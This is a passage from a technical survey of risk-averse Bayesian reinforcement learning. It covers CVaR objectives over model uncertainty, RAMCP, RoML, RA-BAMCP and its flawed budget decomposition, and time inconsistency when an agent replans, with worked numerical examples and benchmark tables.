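Eriksson and Dimitrakakis tested backward induction on a small grid. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and falling into water carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. A second, almost identical grid with the goal elsewhere ensures that some model uncertainty remains. Over about 100 runs, risk-seeking agents lost more than the others relative to the best risk-neutral policy. Risk aversion had no clear benefit, since the risk-averse and risk-neutral agents behaved almost identically, with only a minor difference in the number of falls.

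The policy gradient was tested on an investment problem. At each of up to 20 steps, the investor can take the current reward or pay 0.1 to wait, after which the reward roughly doubles or halves. The agent that maximised CVaR across models was overly cautious, and so was the exponential agent with $\beta = 0.001$. Exponential agents with $\beta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$ behaved much like the risk-neutral ones. This reverses the expected order, since under the exponential objective $\beta = 0.001$ should be closest to neutral. Noise in the optimisation is a likely explanation, as the paper calls for lower variance and faster training.

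CVaR averages over the models under which the policy performs worst, however likely they are, so Eriksson and Dimitrakakis are mistaken in describing their CVaR objective as maximising performance for the "least likely" models. Suppose the operator gives the bad machine model a probability of 0.9. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the epistemic CVaR of a day on the new machine is 0.1 units, which is its value under the bad model, the more likely of the two. The least likely tenth of the posterior is the good model, which would give 0.9 units.

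### Planning for evidence as a game

The same criterion can favour a different plan if the policy may depend on the history. Suppose the operator has ten days, again thinks the two models equally likely, and uses CVaR at $\alpha = 0.75$, which gives the bad model a weight of two-thirds. With that weight, a plan fixed in advance gains 0.37 units for each day on the new machine and 0.6 for each day on the old, so the best fixed plan never tries the new one and has a CVaR of 6. One trial of the new machine, followed by nine days on whichever machine then looks better, has an expected total of 8.73 under the good model and 5.05 under the bad one, which gives a CVaR of 6.28.

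Sharma and colleagues compute history-dependent plans of this kind for a finite list of models. Their starting point is the reweighting form of a coherent risk measure, which turns the problem into a zero-sum game:

$$\max_\pi \min_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_i b(\theta_i)\, E[G \mid \theta_i, \pi].$$

An adversary chooses a belief $b$ from the set $\mathcal{B}$ of beliefs that the risk measure allows, and the agent chooses a plan. The solution is a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own.

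Sharma and colleagues find it by fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly replies to the other's average strategy so far. Done naively, this would require solving a new Bayes-adaptive MDP in every round. Their algorithm, Robust Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RAMCP), instead builds a single search tree of possible histories. Each round has four steps:

1. For every model, simulate all action sequences up to the horizon and add the results to the tree, weighted by the adversary's current belief.
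2. Update the running average of the agent's return under each model.
3. Recompute the action values from the ends of the tree back to the start. The tree combines the weights from all rounds, so these values give the agent's best reply to the adversary's average belief.
4. Solve a linear program for the allowed belief that most reduces the agent's average return, and use it in the next round.

At each history, the final policy picks actions at random, in proportion to the weight each received as the best reply. Sharma and colleagues prove that this version, RAMCP-F, converges to an optimal policy. A faster version, RAMCP-I, updates values during simulation and skips the third step, but it has no such guarantee.

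The first test is a bandit with four arms, two pulls and two models with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Two arms reveal the model immediately. One of them has low but similar payoffs under both models, and the other has a higher average payoff that differs greatly between models. The remaining two arms are noisier, and each is the best choice under one of the models. As $\alpha$ fell, the agent's expected reward under the prior decreased and its performance under the worse model improved. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the adversary can put all its weight on either model, and its responses oscillated while their average converged. RAMCP-I found policies similar in value to those found by RAMCP-F.

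In the second test, a doctor has three treatments for a patient whose health starts at 3 on a scale from 0 (death) to 19. There are 15 possible response profiles, one with prior probability 0.25 and the rest with about 0.054 each. The risk-neutral plan did best when the prior was right, but its results worsened quickly when patients came from a different mix. The plan for $\alpha = 0.2$ was less sensitive to the mix but did worse under the prior, while $\alpha = 0.6$ gained some robustness with little loss of performance. An exponential transformation of the reward did worse for every mix. This result is not evidence against the method of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, which applies the exponential to each model's expected return rather than to the reward.

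The patient problem has a horizon of only four steps, but each round already simulates 81 treatment sequences for each of 15 profiles. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Adaptive policies with neural networks

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) applies the same criterion to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The tasks correspond to models, and the distribution of tasks is the prior. The policy takes the history of the current task as input, so it responds to evidence during a run.

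The simplest method runs a batch of tasks and trains only on those with the lowest returns. When CVaR applies to individual runs, training on the tail can bias the gradient if the algorithm also uses a learned value estimate to reduce noise. This happens because changing the policy also changes how likely the bad runs are. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the bias disappears when the tail consists of tasks, since the policy cannot affect which task it faces.

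Discarding 95 per cent of the data at $\alpha = 0.05$ is still wasteful, and the simple method did not learn in any of the tests with a simulated cheetah. The paper's main algorithm, RoML, trains on the whole batch but samples difficult tasks more often. In a navigation test, the risk-neutral agent learned to take a short route over a bridge that rain can make slippery, while RoML learned a longer, safer path.

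RoML had a higher CVaR across tasks than the risk-neutral method it started from in all 18 comparisons on simulated robots. The gains ranged from about 0.1 per cent to 17 per cent, with the largest for a simulated cheetah whose body mass varied between tasks. Average return also rose slightly in five comparisons. RoML requires a known task distribution and some control over which tasks the agent trains on, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than in a hospital.

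### Mixing the mean with the worst models

At a small $\alpha$, CVaR ignores how a policy performs under most models. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add the mean back:

$$J_{\text{soft}}(\pi) = (1-\lambda)\,E_\mu\big[E[G\mid\theta]\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(E[G\mid\theta]\big).$$

The opponent can now multiply each model's probability by any factor from $1-\lambda$ to $1-\lambda+\lambda/\alpha$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the range is 0.5 to 2.17, so no model loses more than half its probability.

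The agent has a fixed batch of data and looks for a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state. Finding the best one is NP-hard even without risk aversion, because the same policy has to work under several models. For small problems, Lobo and colleagues find the best deterministic policy with a mixed-integer linear program. The program represents how often the policy visits each state under each model, and uses binary variables to force the policy to choose the same action in a given state under every model.

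They also prove that, if the prior is right, the policy's true return is on average at least as high as its soft-robust value. A policy planned with a point estimate usually earns less than predicted, because planning favours actions whose estimated values happen to be too high.

In a pest-control problem with 300 observed transitions, the policy for the average model had the highest mean profit but a significant chance of losing more than 5,000 dollars. The soft-robust policies achieved better combinations of mean and worst-case profit than earlier methods based on VaR. In a cancer-treatment test, increasing $\lambda$ improved the worst-case return on the 100 sampled models used for training, but not consistently on 50 new samples. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the training tail contains only ten models, so a policy can easily overfit to them.

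A stationary policy does not store past evidence. Lobo and colleagues point out that the physical state may contain some of it, since a patient's condition, for example, can partly reveal how well a treatment works. They add that policies with access to the full history may do better.

Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*, extend the approach to losses other than total cost, such as the distance between the agent's behaviour and an expert's. They apply a coherent risk measure to the loss across models and improve the policy by gradient steps. For CVaR, each step averages the gradients from the worst sampled models. The policy is again stationary, and the posterior changes only between episodes.

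They tested the method on Frozen Lake, a standard grid problem, with 50 independent data sets. The table gives the mean total cost, which would be 32.50 for the best policy under the true model.

| Method | 5 data points | 50 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 37.06 | 33.34 |
| Robust Q-learning, best of three settings | 35.22 | 32.86 |
| Posterior, α = 1 (risk-neutral) | 33.89 | 32.78 |
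| Posterior, α = 0.5 | 33.10 | 32.76 |
| Posterior, α = 0.1 | 32.85 | 32.74 |

With five data points, using the posterior without risk aversion removes about 70 per cent of the point estimate's excess cost. Adding risk aversion reduces the mean cost further, which is surprising because it is the risk-neutral objective that targets the mean. If the true model were drawn from the prior for each data set, no policy could have a lower average cost than an exactly optimised risk-neutral one. The result therefore reflects either the particular environment, which was the same for all data sets, or imperfect optimisation.

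### When the model changes at every step

For larger problems, Lobo and colleagues replace the average of the models' returns with the return of an average model, and let the opponent choose new weights in every state. Standard dynamic programming can solve the resulting problem, but this formulation allows the model to change from step to step.

In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process yields a reward of 1 per period until it stops. Its survival probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.5. If the survival probability stays fixed, the expected discounted total is 1.39, because a process that has survived for a while probably has a high survival probability. If a new probability is drawn every period, past survival gives no information about future survival, and the total is 1.33. So when the model is fixed, even the mean does not satisfy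 a recursion over physical states, and Benyamine and colleagues prove that the same is true of CVaR and entropic risk.

*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the model changes at every step, and applies entropic risk to model uncertainty and chance together. The posterior then matters only through its mean. For example, an arm that is equally likely to always pay 1 or always pay 0 becomes a fair coin if the model is redrawn before every pull. The optimal policy depends on the time and the physical state, but not on evidence about the model. Time matters because discounting makes later gambles smaller, and entropic risk penalises small gambles proportionally less, so the effective risk aversion at step $t$ is $\beta\gamma^t$.

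Hau and colleagues also use the entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), a coherent measure that is never higher than CVaR at the same $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(Z) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\alpha\Big\}.$$

Hau and colleagues solve the entropic problem for a grid of $\beta$ values and keep the policy with the best result. In the river-swim test, its EVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ was 50, against 45 for Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's method and 34 for that of Lobo and colleagues. In a population-control problem, the scores were −7,020, −8,628 and −8,714, in the same order. These tests favour the new method because they measure the risk of the total return in environments whose model keeps changing, and the other two methods don't account for chance within a model. A risk-neutral method scored only 7 in river-swim but −7,259 in population control, ahead of both methods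 that are averse to model uncertainty alone. Hau and colleagues attribute this to the population problem's large model uncertainty, which has little effect on the return but makes those two methods too conservative.

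## CVaR of the total return in a Bayes-adaptive MDP

An agent that is averse only to model uncertainty accepts any amount of bad luck within a model. RASR penalises chance as well, but assumes that the model changes at every step, so its agent has nothing to learn. Rigter and colleagues keep the model fixed, let the policy respond to evidence, and apply CVaR to the total return:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G).$$

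The distribution of $G$ includes both the draw of the model from the prior and the randomness of the transitions, so its CVaR is the pooled criterion $J_{\text{pool}}$ with an adaptive policy. This criterion is also static, so a plan that is optimal at the start may not look optimal later.

An agent that maximises the mean return needs to know only the physical state and the belief. Under CVaR, the best action can also depend on the reward collected so far, because a gamble that could push a poor run into the tail may leave a good run outside it. Rigter and colleagues keep the history in the state, so the agent can work out both the belief and the reward so far.

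### One allowance for models and outcomes

In the reweighting form of CVaR, an opponent may multiply the probability of any run by at most $1/\alpha$. Rigter and colleagues split this factor into two parts. The opponent multiplies the prior probability of each model by $\delta(\theta)$ and the probability of each transition within that model by $\xi_\theta$. Their Proposition 1 states that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\delta,\,\xi} E_{\delta,\xi}[G] \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le \delta(\theta)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\xi_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

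for every model and every run. The distorted prior and the distorted transition probabilities must still sum to one. The cap applies to the product, so an opponent that makes a bad model more likely has less left for making bad luck within that model more likely.

For the arm that wins with probability 0.8 or 0.2, $\alpha = 0.75$ gives a cap of 1.33. The opponent can raise the bad model's probability from 0.5 to 0.6, a factor of 1.2, and that model's chance of failure from 0.8 to 0.889, a factor of 1.11. The product of these factors reaches the cap. The good model's probability falls to 0.4, so the opponent can raise its chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.333. The expected payoff is then 0.6 × 0.111 + 0.4 × 0.667 = 0.333, the pooled value. An opponent that distorts only the outcomes gets no lower than 0.367, because failure under the bad model becomes certain at a factor of 1.25, which is below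 the cap.

Rigter and colleagues write $\xi_\theta$ as a function of the current state, action and next state, but the opponent's distortion generally has to depend on the history as well. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin twice and receives a reward of 1 for each head. At $\alpha = 0.75$, the CVaR of the total reward is 0.667. An opponent that has to distort both tosses in the same way can lower the expected total only to 0.845. To reach 0.667, it has to make tails certain after a first head and leave the second toss fair after a first tail. The proposition holds if the distortions can depend on the history.

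### A game with a remaining budget

Proposition 1 requires a separate set of distortions for every possible model, and there may be infinitely many. Rigter and colleagues therefore let the opponent distort the posterior mean probabilities $\bar p_\mu$ directly, which has the same effect as distorting the models and their transitions together. The state also includes a number $y$ between 0 and 1 that tracks how much distortion is still allowed.

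The game starts with $y = \alpha$. After the agent picks an action, the opponent chooses a factor $\xi(s')$ for each possible next state. No factor may exceed $1/y$, and the distorted probabilities must sum to one. Once the next state is known, the budget variable becomes $y\,\xi(s')$. The values follow the recursion

$$V(s,h,y) = \max_a \Big[R(s,a) + \min_\xi \sum_{s'} \xi(s')\,\bar p_\mu(s'\mid s,a)\,V\big(s',h',y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big],$$

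where $h$ is the history, $\mu$ is the posterior it implies, and $h'$ is the history after the transition.

The larger $y$ is, the less the opponent can distort probabilities. In the one-pull example, $y$ rises from 0.75 to 1 after a failure, so the opponent could not distort a second pull. After a win, $y$ falls to 0.5, so the opponent could still double a probability. Yinlam Chow and colleagues introduced this budget variable in 2015 for MDPs with known probabilities. Rigter and colleagues extended it to the Bayes-adaptive case in their Proposition 2, where they claim that the value of the game equals the best achievable CVaR, but this equality is false as stated.

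### Searching the game tree

The number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and the opponent has a continuous range of distortions at each step. The algorithm of Rigter and colleagues, Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Monte Carlo Planning (RA-BAMCP), uses simulated runs to build the more promising parts of the game tree. Agent, opponent and chance nodes alternate. Each simulation works as follows:

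1. At an agent node, the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.
2. At an opponent node, it picks from a finite list of distortions the one with the lowest estimated value minus a similar bonus. As visits accumulate, it adds new distortions to the list.
3. At a chance node, it draws the next state from the distorted probabilities and updates the history and the budget.
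4. When it reaches a new node, it finishes the run with a simple default policy and uses the resulting rewards to update the averages at every node it passed.

Gradually lengthening the list in the second step is called progressive widening. An opponent node with $N$ visits gets a new distortion whenever its list has at most $N^{0.2}$ entries. After 100,000 visits the list has only about ten entries, so it matters a great deal which distortions it contains.

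RA-BAMCP chooses distortions by Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process to the values estimated so far. This statistical model predicts a value for every untried distortion and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. RA-BAMCP next adds the distortion with the lowest prediction minus twice its uncertainty, which favours distortions that look damaging and those about which little is known.

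Rigter and colleagues give a proof that, with high probability, this procedure eventually adds a distortion as close to the best as desired. The proof has a gap because it assumes that the Gaussian process's function class contains every continuous function, when it contains only infinitely smooth ones. The value of a distortion usually has kinks, because the slope of CVaR changes abruptly when a new outcome enters the tail. The experiments also fix the exploration constant at 2, but the theorem requires it to grow with the number of distortions.

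RA-BAMCP builds on BAMCP, a risk-neutral algorithm that saves computation by root sampling. BAMCP draws one model from the current posterior at the start of each simulation and uses it throughout, so it never has to compute a posterior inside the tree. RA-BAMCP cannot do this because its distorted probabilities must sum to one, and that constraint depends on $\bar p_\mu$, so the algorithm needs the posterior at every chance node. In practice, this restricts it to priors that are easy to update, such as Dirichlet distributions.

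### The betting game

In the first experiment the agent starts with 10 units of money and plays six rounds. In each round it stakes 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units and wins or loses that amount. The chance of winning has a Beta prior with parameters 10/11 and 1/11, so its mean is 10/11. Rigter and colleagues ran each method for 2,000 episodes, drawing a new true model from the prior for each episode. The table gives the CVaR at the $\alpha$ that each method was set to optimise, and the mean final amount.

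| Method | CVaR, α = 0.03 | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 | 10.00 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Value iteration on the game | 10.00 | 10.00 | 20.77 | 44.15 |
| Value iteration, mean model only | 0.00 | 15.72 | 19.33 | 39.86 |
| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 27.34 | 19.85 | 46.65 |
| BAMCP (risk-neutral) | 0.00 | 59.36 | 17.07 | 59.36 |

At $\alpha = 0.03$ RA-BAMCP hardly bets, although the odds are very favourable on average, because the prior gives a small probability to games that are almost impossible to win. Under this prior, the probability of losing the first three rounds is 3.5 per cent. A planner that treats the mean of 10/11 as the true probability of winning a round calculates it as only 0.08 per cent. As a result, the worst 3 per cent of its runs ended with nothing, as the row for the mean model shows.

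*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports the same kind of failure in a driving task. An agent with a CVaR objective and a point estimate of the crash probability was unsafe while it had few observations of the hazard. An agent that kept a set of plausible probabilities, rather than a posterior, avoided the dangerous shortcut from the start.

At $\alpha = 0.2$ the CVaRs of the four risk-averse methods are too close to rank, since each has a standard error of about 1. The methods' mean returns differ more, from 39.86 to 46.84. Rigter's thesis, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), which includes the Bayes-adaptive work, shows that several policies can share the optimal CVaR. It also gives a method for choosing the one with the highest mean, but this method assumes a known MDP.

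RA-BAMCP took 18 seconds per episode at $\alpha = 0.03$ and 79 seconds at $\alpha = 0.2$, while value iteration on the game took 8,620 seconds. However, value iteration runs only once, and the agent can reuse the result. Over all 2,000 episodes, RA-BAMCP took longer in total, and at $\alpha = 0.2$ it passed value iteration's running time after about 110 episodes. Its main benefit is that it can handle problems too large for value iteration.

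### The navigation test

The second experiment is one of these. A car crosses a road network with four types of road, and each section turns out to be fast, medium or slow. The agent does not know how often each type is slow. For every type, it starts with Dirichlet counts of 1, 1 and 0.4, which give the expected times below.

| Road | Fast, medium, slow | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1, 2, 18 | 4.25 |
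| Main road | 2, 4, 13 | 4.67 |
| Street | 4, 5, 11 | 5.58 |
| Lane | 7, 7, 8 | 7.17 |

The car receives a reward of 80 for reaching its destination and loses 1 per unit of time. The results below are again from 2,000 episodes.

| Method | CVaR, α = 0.03 | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 23.51 | 29.56 | 27.76 | 38.33 |
| Value iteration, mean model only | 20.65 | 30.13 | 20.42 | 36.64 |
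| Policy gradient | 23.92 | 28.97 | 24.70 | 49.67 |
| BAMCP (risk-neutral) | 5.56 | 50.16 | 21.46 | 50.16 |

At $\alpha = 0.2$, RA-BAMCP's mean return was about 12 units lower than BAMCP's, but it did about 6 units better in the tail. The planner that used only the mean model lost even more mean return and did no better in the tail than BAMCP. It treats slow sections as independent, although one slow section is evidence that the next on the same type of road will be slow too. The mean model therefore gives a probability of 2.8 per cent for two slow sections in a row, whereas the true predictive probability is 6.9 per cent.

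Policy gradient did slightly better than RA-BAMCP at $\alpha = 0.03$, by about two standard errors after roughly ten hours of training. At $\alpha = 0.2$, its mean was almost the same as the risk-neutral planner's, and its CVaR of 24.70 was better than the planner's 21.46 but below RA-BAMCP's 27.76. Rigter and colleagues attribute policy gradient's uneven results to local optima.

They also replaced Bayesian optimisation with random distortions and doubled the number of simulations to compensate. In navigation, the CVaR fell from 23.51 to 16.06 at $\alpha = 0.03$, but only from 27.76 to 26.84 at $\alpha = 0.2$. The larger drop at $\alpha = 0.03$ is consistent with the opponent's wider range of choices there, since it may multiply a probability by as much as 33 and ten random distortions cover that range poorly.

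### The flaw in the budget decomposition

The budget recursion computes CVaR correctly for a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues also let the agent choose its action after seeing $y$. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that letting the agent choose this way can give the wrong value, however finely the algorithm divides the range of $y$.

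In an example from Hau and colleagues, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the process starts in one of two states with equal probability. The second state gives a reward of 200. In the first state, the agent has three actions.

| Action in the first state | Payoff | CVaR of the whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | −600 with probability 0.25, otherwise 600 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | −100 or 400, equally likely | 50 |

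The best plan is $a_3$, with a CVaR of 50. The budget recursion reports 100 and never selects $a_3$.

To see why, suppose the agent plays $a_2$ when $y$ is at most 0.5 and $a_1$ when it is higher. In this example, the value of $y$ on arrival in the first state equals the probability the opponent has given that state. If the opponent keeps this probability at or below 0.5, the agent's expected return is $200(1-y)$, which is at least 100. If the opponent goes above 0.5, the agent plays $a_1$ and the expected return is $400y - 100$, which is more than 100. The opponent therefore chooses exactly 0.5, and the game has a value of 100.

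When the agent runs this plan, there is no opponent. The agent arrives in the first state with $y = 0.5$, plays $a_2$ and receives nothing, so the returns are 0 and 200 and the CVaR is 0. It never makes the switch to $a_1$ that deters the opponent in the calculation.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain that, in general, the recursion never assigns a policy a value below its true CVaR. The two are equal if the policy ignores the budget, but the recursion can overvalue a policy that reacts to it. A search for the highest value therefore tends to select the policies whose values are most inflated.

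### Does the flaw carry over to unknown models?

Hau and colleagues list the Bayes-adaptive method among those that their result shows are not optimal. They describe it as an extension without proof, although Rigter and colleagues give a proof in their appendix. Neither Hau and colleagues nor Godbout and Durand work through the Bayes-adaptive game, so what follows is an inference from their results.

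The agent policies in Proposition 2 depend on the state, the history and $y$, so the agent sees the opponent's remaining budget. An ordinary MDP is a Bayes-adaptive MDP whose prior puts all its probability on a single model, so the example above is a counterexample to Proposition 2. The best achievable CVaR is 50, but the value of the game is 100.

The problem remains when the agent is uncertain about the model. Suppose two models are equally likely and the first observation reveals which is true. Under one model the agent then faces the three actions above, and under the other it receives 200. Each plan has the same pooled distribution of returns as before, so the 50 and the 100 are also unchanged.

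The error is in the step of the proof that compares the probability of each run with and without the opponent. That step assumes that the policy fixes the undistorted probabilities. If the policy depends on $y$, changing the distortions also changes the agent's actions, so there is no longer one fixed distribution of runs to distort.

Proposition 2 holds if the agent is not allowed to see $y$, since the opponent then faces a fixed policy over histories, and the budget calculation is correct for fixed policies. But the recursion and the tree search no longer solve the problem, because the agent would have to choose the same action at every node with the same history, whatever the budget. RA-BAMCP chooses an action separately at each node, so it has the same flaw.

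The figures in the tables are still sound, since Rigter and colleagues measured the returns that each policy obtained. Their description of RA-BAMCP as near-optimal in the betting game needs checking, because they compared it with value iteration that relies on the same decomposition.

At $\alpha = 0.03$ a direct argument supports them. The first three rounds are all losses with probability 3.5 per cent, which is more than $\alpha$, so the CVaR of any policy is at most its average return over those runs. After three losses the chance of winning the next round is 0.23, and two further wins raise it only to 0.48. Every later bet therefore loses money on average, and no policy can average more than 10 over those runs. Never betting guarantees 10, so it is optimal, and the score of 9.98 is close to the best possible. At $\alpha = 0.2$ there is no such simple bound, and the optimum could be higher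 than the 20.77 that value iteration achieves.

### Tracking the reward instead of the budget

Hau and colleagues point out that the flaw does not affect methods that add the reward so far to the state. These methods use the threshold form of CVaR, which leaves only an expectation to optimize once the threshold $u$ is fixed. Dynamic programming over the history, or over the state, belief and reward so far, therefore gives the right answer, and an outer search finds the best $u$. In the three-action example, the best threshold is 200, which gives $a_3$ a value of 200 − 2 × (0.25 × 300) = 50 and the other two actions a value of 0.

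The same approach would settle the open question in the betting game. The final amount is a whole number from 0 to 70, and the best threshold is always one of the possible returns, so solving 71 small dynamic programs is enough. A tree search without an opponent could also use root sampling again and would not need to restrict the prior.

The drawback is that the reward so far can take any value in a wide continuous range, while $y$ always lies between 0 and 1, which Godbout and Durand still regard as a practical advantage of the budget method. They prove that the method's other supposed advantage, a single solution for every $\alpha$, is impossible in general. In the three-action example, the best action is $a_2$ at $\alpha = 0.25$, $a_3$ at 0.5 and $a_1$ at 0.75, but the agent arrives in the first state with a budget of $y = 0.5$ in all three cases, so a rule based only on the state and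 the budget cannot select the best action for each $\alpha$.

### Larger problems

Rigter and colleagues suggest guiding the tree search with a neural network, as the Go program AlphaGo does. Most later neural-network methods simplify the criterion instead. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022), also a chapter of Rigter's thesis, trains an agent from a fixed data set. An ensemble of learned models replaces the posterior, and disagreement between its members measures epistemic uncertainty. The method gives more weight to bad transitions sampled from the ensemble, which penalises actions with high epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty and keeps the agent close to the data. It applies the risk measure to individual transitions, so it does not optimise the CVaR of the total return.

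*RACER* (2024), a method for learning to drive fast with fewer crashes, applies CVaR to a distribution of returns that includes epistemic uncertainty. Its policy depends only on the current state, so it cannot account for what the vehicle will learn later in the run.

In meta-learning, *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) applies CVaR across tasks, as RoML does. Its test used 80 navigation goals and four training runs. With a more reliable estimate of where the tail begins, the average return was −19.2, against −21.1 for the risk-neutral method. The CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ improved from −29.2 to −28.4, but this 0.8 difference is smaller than the margin of error of 1.37 reported for the risk-neutral result.

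## Why plans change when beliefs are updated

An agent with a static criterion ranks plans by their risk at the start. If it applies the same criterion again after an observation, using the updated posterior and the remaining steps, the ranking may change. Lin and colleagues call a criterion time-consistent if the policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at every later stage, whatever the agent has observed. CVaR over a posterior is not time-consistent, even in a problem with one observation and one decision.

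### A machine and an inspection

A machine is equally likely to be sound, with a reward of 1, or faulty, with a reward of 0. The agent sees the result of an inspection that is right 80 per cent of the time, then chooses between the machine and a fallback with a reward of 0.05. It evaluates plans using $J_{\text{model}}$ with CVaR at $\alpha = 0.75$, so it calculates each plan's expected reward under both models and averages over the worst three-quarters of the prior. That tail contains all of the worse model's probability and half of the better model's, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

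| Plan | If sound | If faulty | CVaR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the machine whatever the result | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Use it only after a good result | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.297 | 0.425 |
| Use it only after a bad result | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.087 | 0.125 |
| Never use it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the second row, a sound machine passes the inspection with probability 0.8, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81. A faulty machine passes with probability 0.2, so its expected payoff is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The CVaR is 0.81/3 + 2 × 0.04/3 = 0.297. The best plan is to use the machine and ignore the inspection.

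If the inspection result is bad, the probability that the machine is sound falls to 0.2, and the worst three-quarters of the new posterior contains only the faulty model. The machine is then worth 0, so the agent switches to the fallback. If the result is good, the machine is worth (0.2 × 0 + 0.55 × 1) / 0.75 = 0.733, and the agent uses it. An agent that recalculates after the inspection therefore carries out the second plan in the table, although it had preferred the first.

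The agent already knew that a bad result had a probability of one half, and it knew what it would then believe, so nothing unexpected caused the change of plan. Bayes' rule doesn't cause the change either, since a risk-neutral agent values the machine at 0.2 after a bad result and keeps using it.

The plan changes because the agent applies the same tail fraction again to the updated posterior. In the reweighting form of CVaR, the opponent may multiply a model's probability by at most 1.33. At the start, this raises the probability of a fault from 0.5 to 0.667. If the agent kept that pessimistic prior and updated it after the bad result, the probability of a fault would be 8/9 and the machine would be worth 0.111, more than the fallback. An agent that recalculates starts from the undistorted posterior, where the probability of a fault is 0.8, and lets the opponent multiply by up to 1.33 again.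 A factor of 1.25 is enough to make the fault certain and the machine worth 0. The same reversal occurs for any fallback worth between 0 and 0.111.

Pooling the two kinds of uncertainty does not help. Under $J_{\text{pool}}$, the first plan is again worth 0.333, the second is worth 0.233, and the machine is worth 0 after a bad result.

In some problems the agent is certain to change its mind. Pflug and Pichler (2015), in *Time Consistent Decisions and Temporal Decomposition of Coherent Risk Functionals*, note that one option can look less risky than another now but more risky later in almost every case. For example, suppose a second machine always pays the same amount, but the agent doesn't know whether that amount is 0.6 (probability 0.5), 1 (probability 0.375) or 0 (probability 0.125). At $\alpha = 0.5$ the machine is worth (0.125 × 0 + 0.375 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.45, so the agent prefers a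 certain 0.48. A label then reveals only whether the amount is 0.6. If it is, the machine is worth 0.6. Otherwise the machine pays 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25, so it is worth 0.5. Both values exceed 0.48, so the agent now prefers the machine whatever the label shows.

### Three kinds of agent

Economists met the same difficulty in another form. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who gives pleasures less weight the further away they are. As time passes, the distances shrink and the weights change, so unless the consumer discounts at a constant rate, they generally abandon the original plan even if nothing unexpected happens. Strotz did not consider risk, but the three responses he described apply equally well to the inspection problem.

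- The committed agent binds itself to the original plan. It uses the machine even after a bad result, and its plan is worth 0.333 as seen from the start.
- The naive agent does not foresee its change of mind. It expects to follow the plan worth 0.333 but carries out the one worth 0.297.
- The sophisticated agent foresees the change and considers only plans that it will actually follow. Strotz calls this "consistent planning".

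The naive and sophisticated agents act alike when only the inspection is ahead, but they can differ on an earlier decision. Suppose that before the inspection a rival offers 0.31 for the right to make the choice and keep the payoff. The naive agent refuses because it expects 0.333, but it ends up following a plan it values at 0.297. The sophisticated agent accepts. The committed agent refuses and does better than either, by the criterion all three hold at the start. The sophisticated agent would pay up to 0.037, the difference between the two plans, for a device that removes its later choice. It also has a reason to refuse the inspection, because without a result it would keep using the machine.

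Strotz saw many examples of people binding themselves, often at some sacrifice. He thought the practice would be even more common if people were not unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, which makes them want to keep their options open. This uncertainty matters less for a Bayes-adaptive agent, whose plan can already specify a response to every observation that its prior allows. Commitment does harm mainly when the prior is wrong. A program that computes a full history-dependent policy once and then runs it is the committed agent. A program that replans after each observation with the original $\alpha$ is the naive one, often without its designer intending it.

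### Carrying the risk level along each history

A replanning agent can keep to the original plan if it changes its tail fraction as it learns. For the payoff $Z$ of a fixed plan and an observation $h$ with probability $p_h$, Hau and colleagues give a decomposition that they take from Pflug and Pichler:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\zeta} \sum_h \zeta_h\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha \zeta_h / p_h}(Z \mid h) \quad \text{subject to } \zeta_h \le \frac{p_h}{\alpha},\; \sum_h \zeta_h = 1.$$

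Here $\zeta_h$ is the distorted probability the opponent assigns to the observation. If the opponent makes an observation more likely, the agent uses a larger tail fraction afterwards, so it is less risk-averse. This tail fraction is the budget variable in the game that RA-BAMCP searches.

When the plan is to use the machine whatever the result, a bad result has probability 1/3 × 0.2 + 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.6 under the pessimistic prior and 0.5 under the true prior. The tail fraction after a bad result is therefore 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.9.

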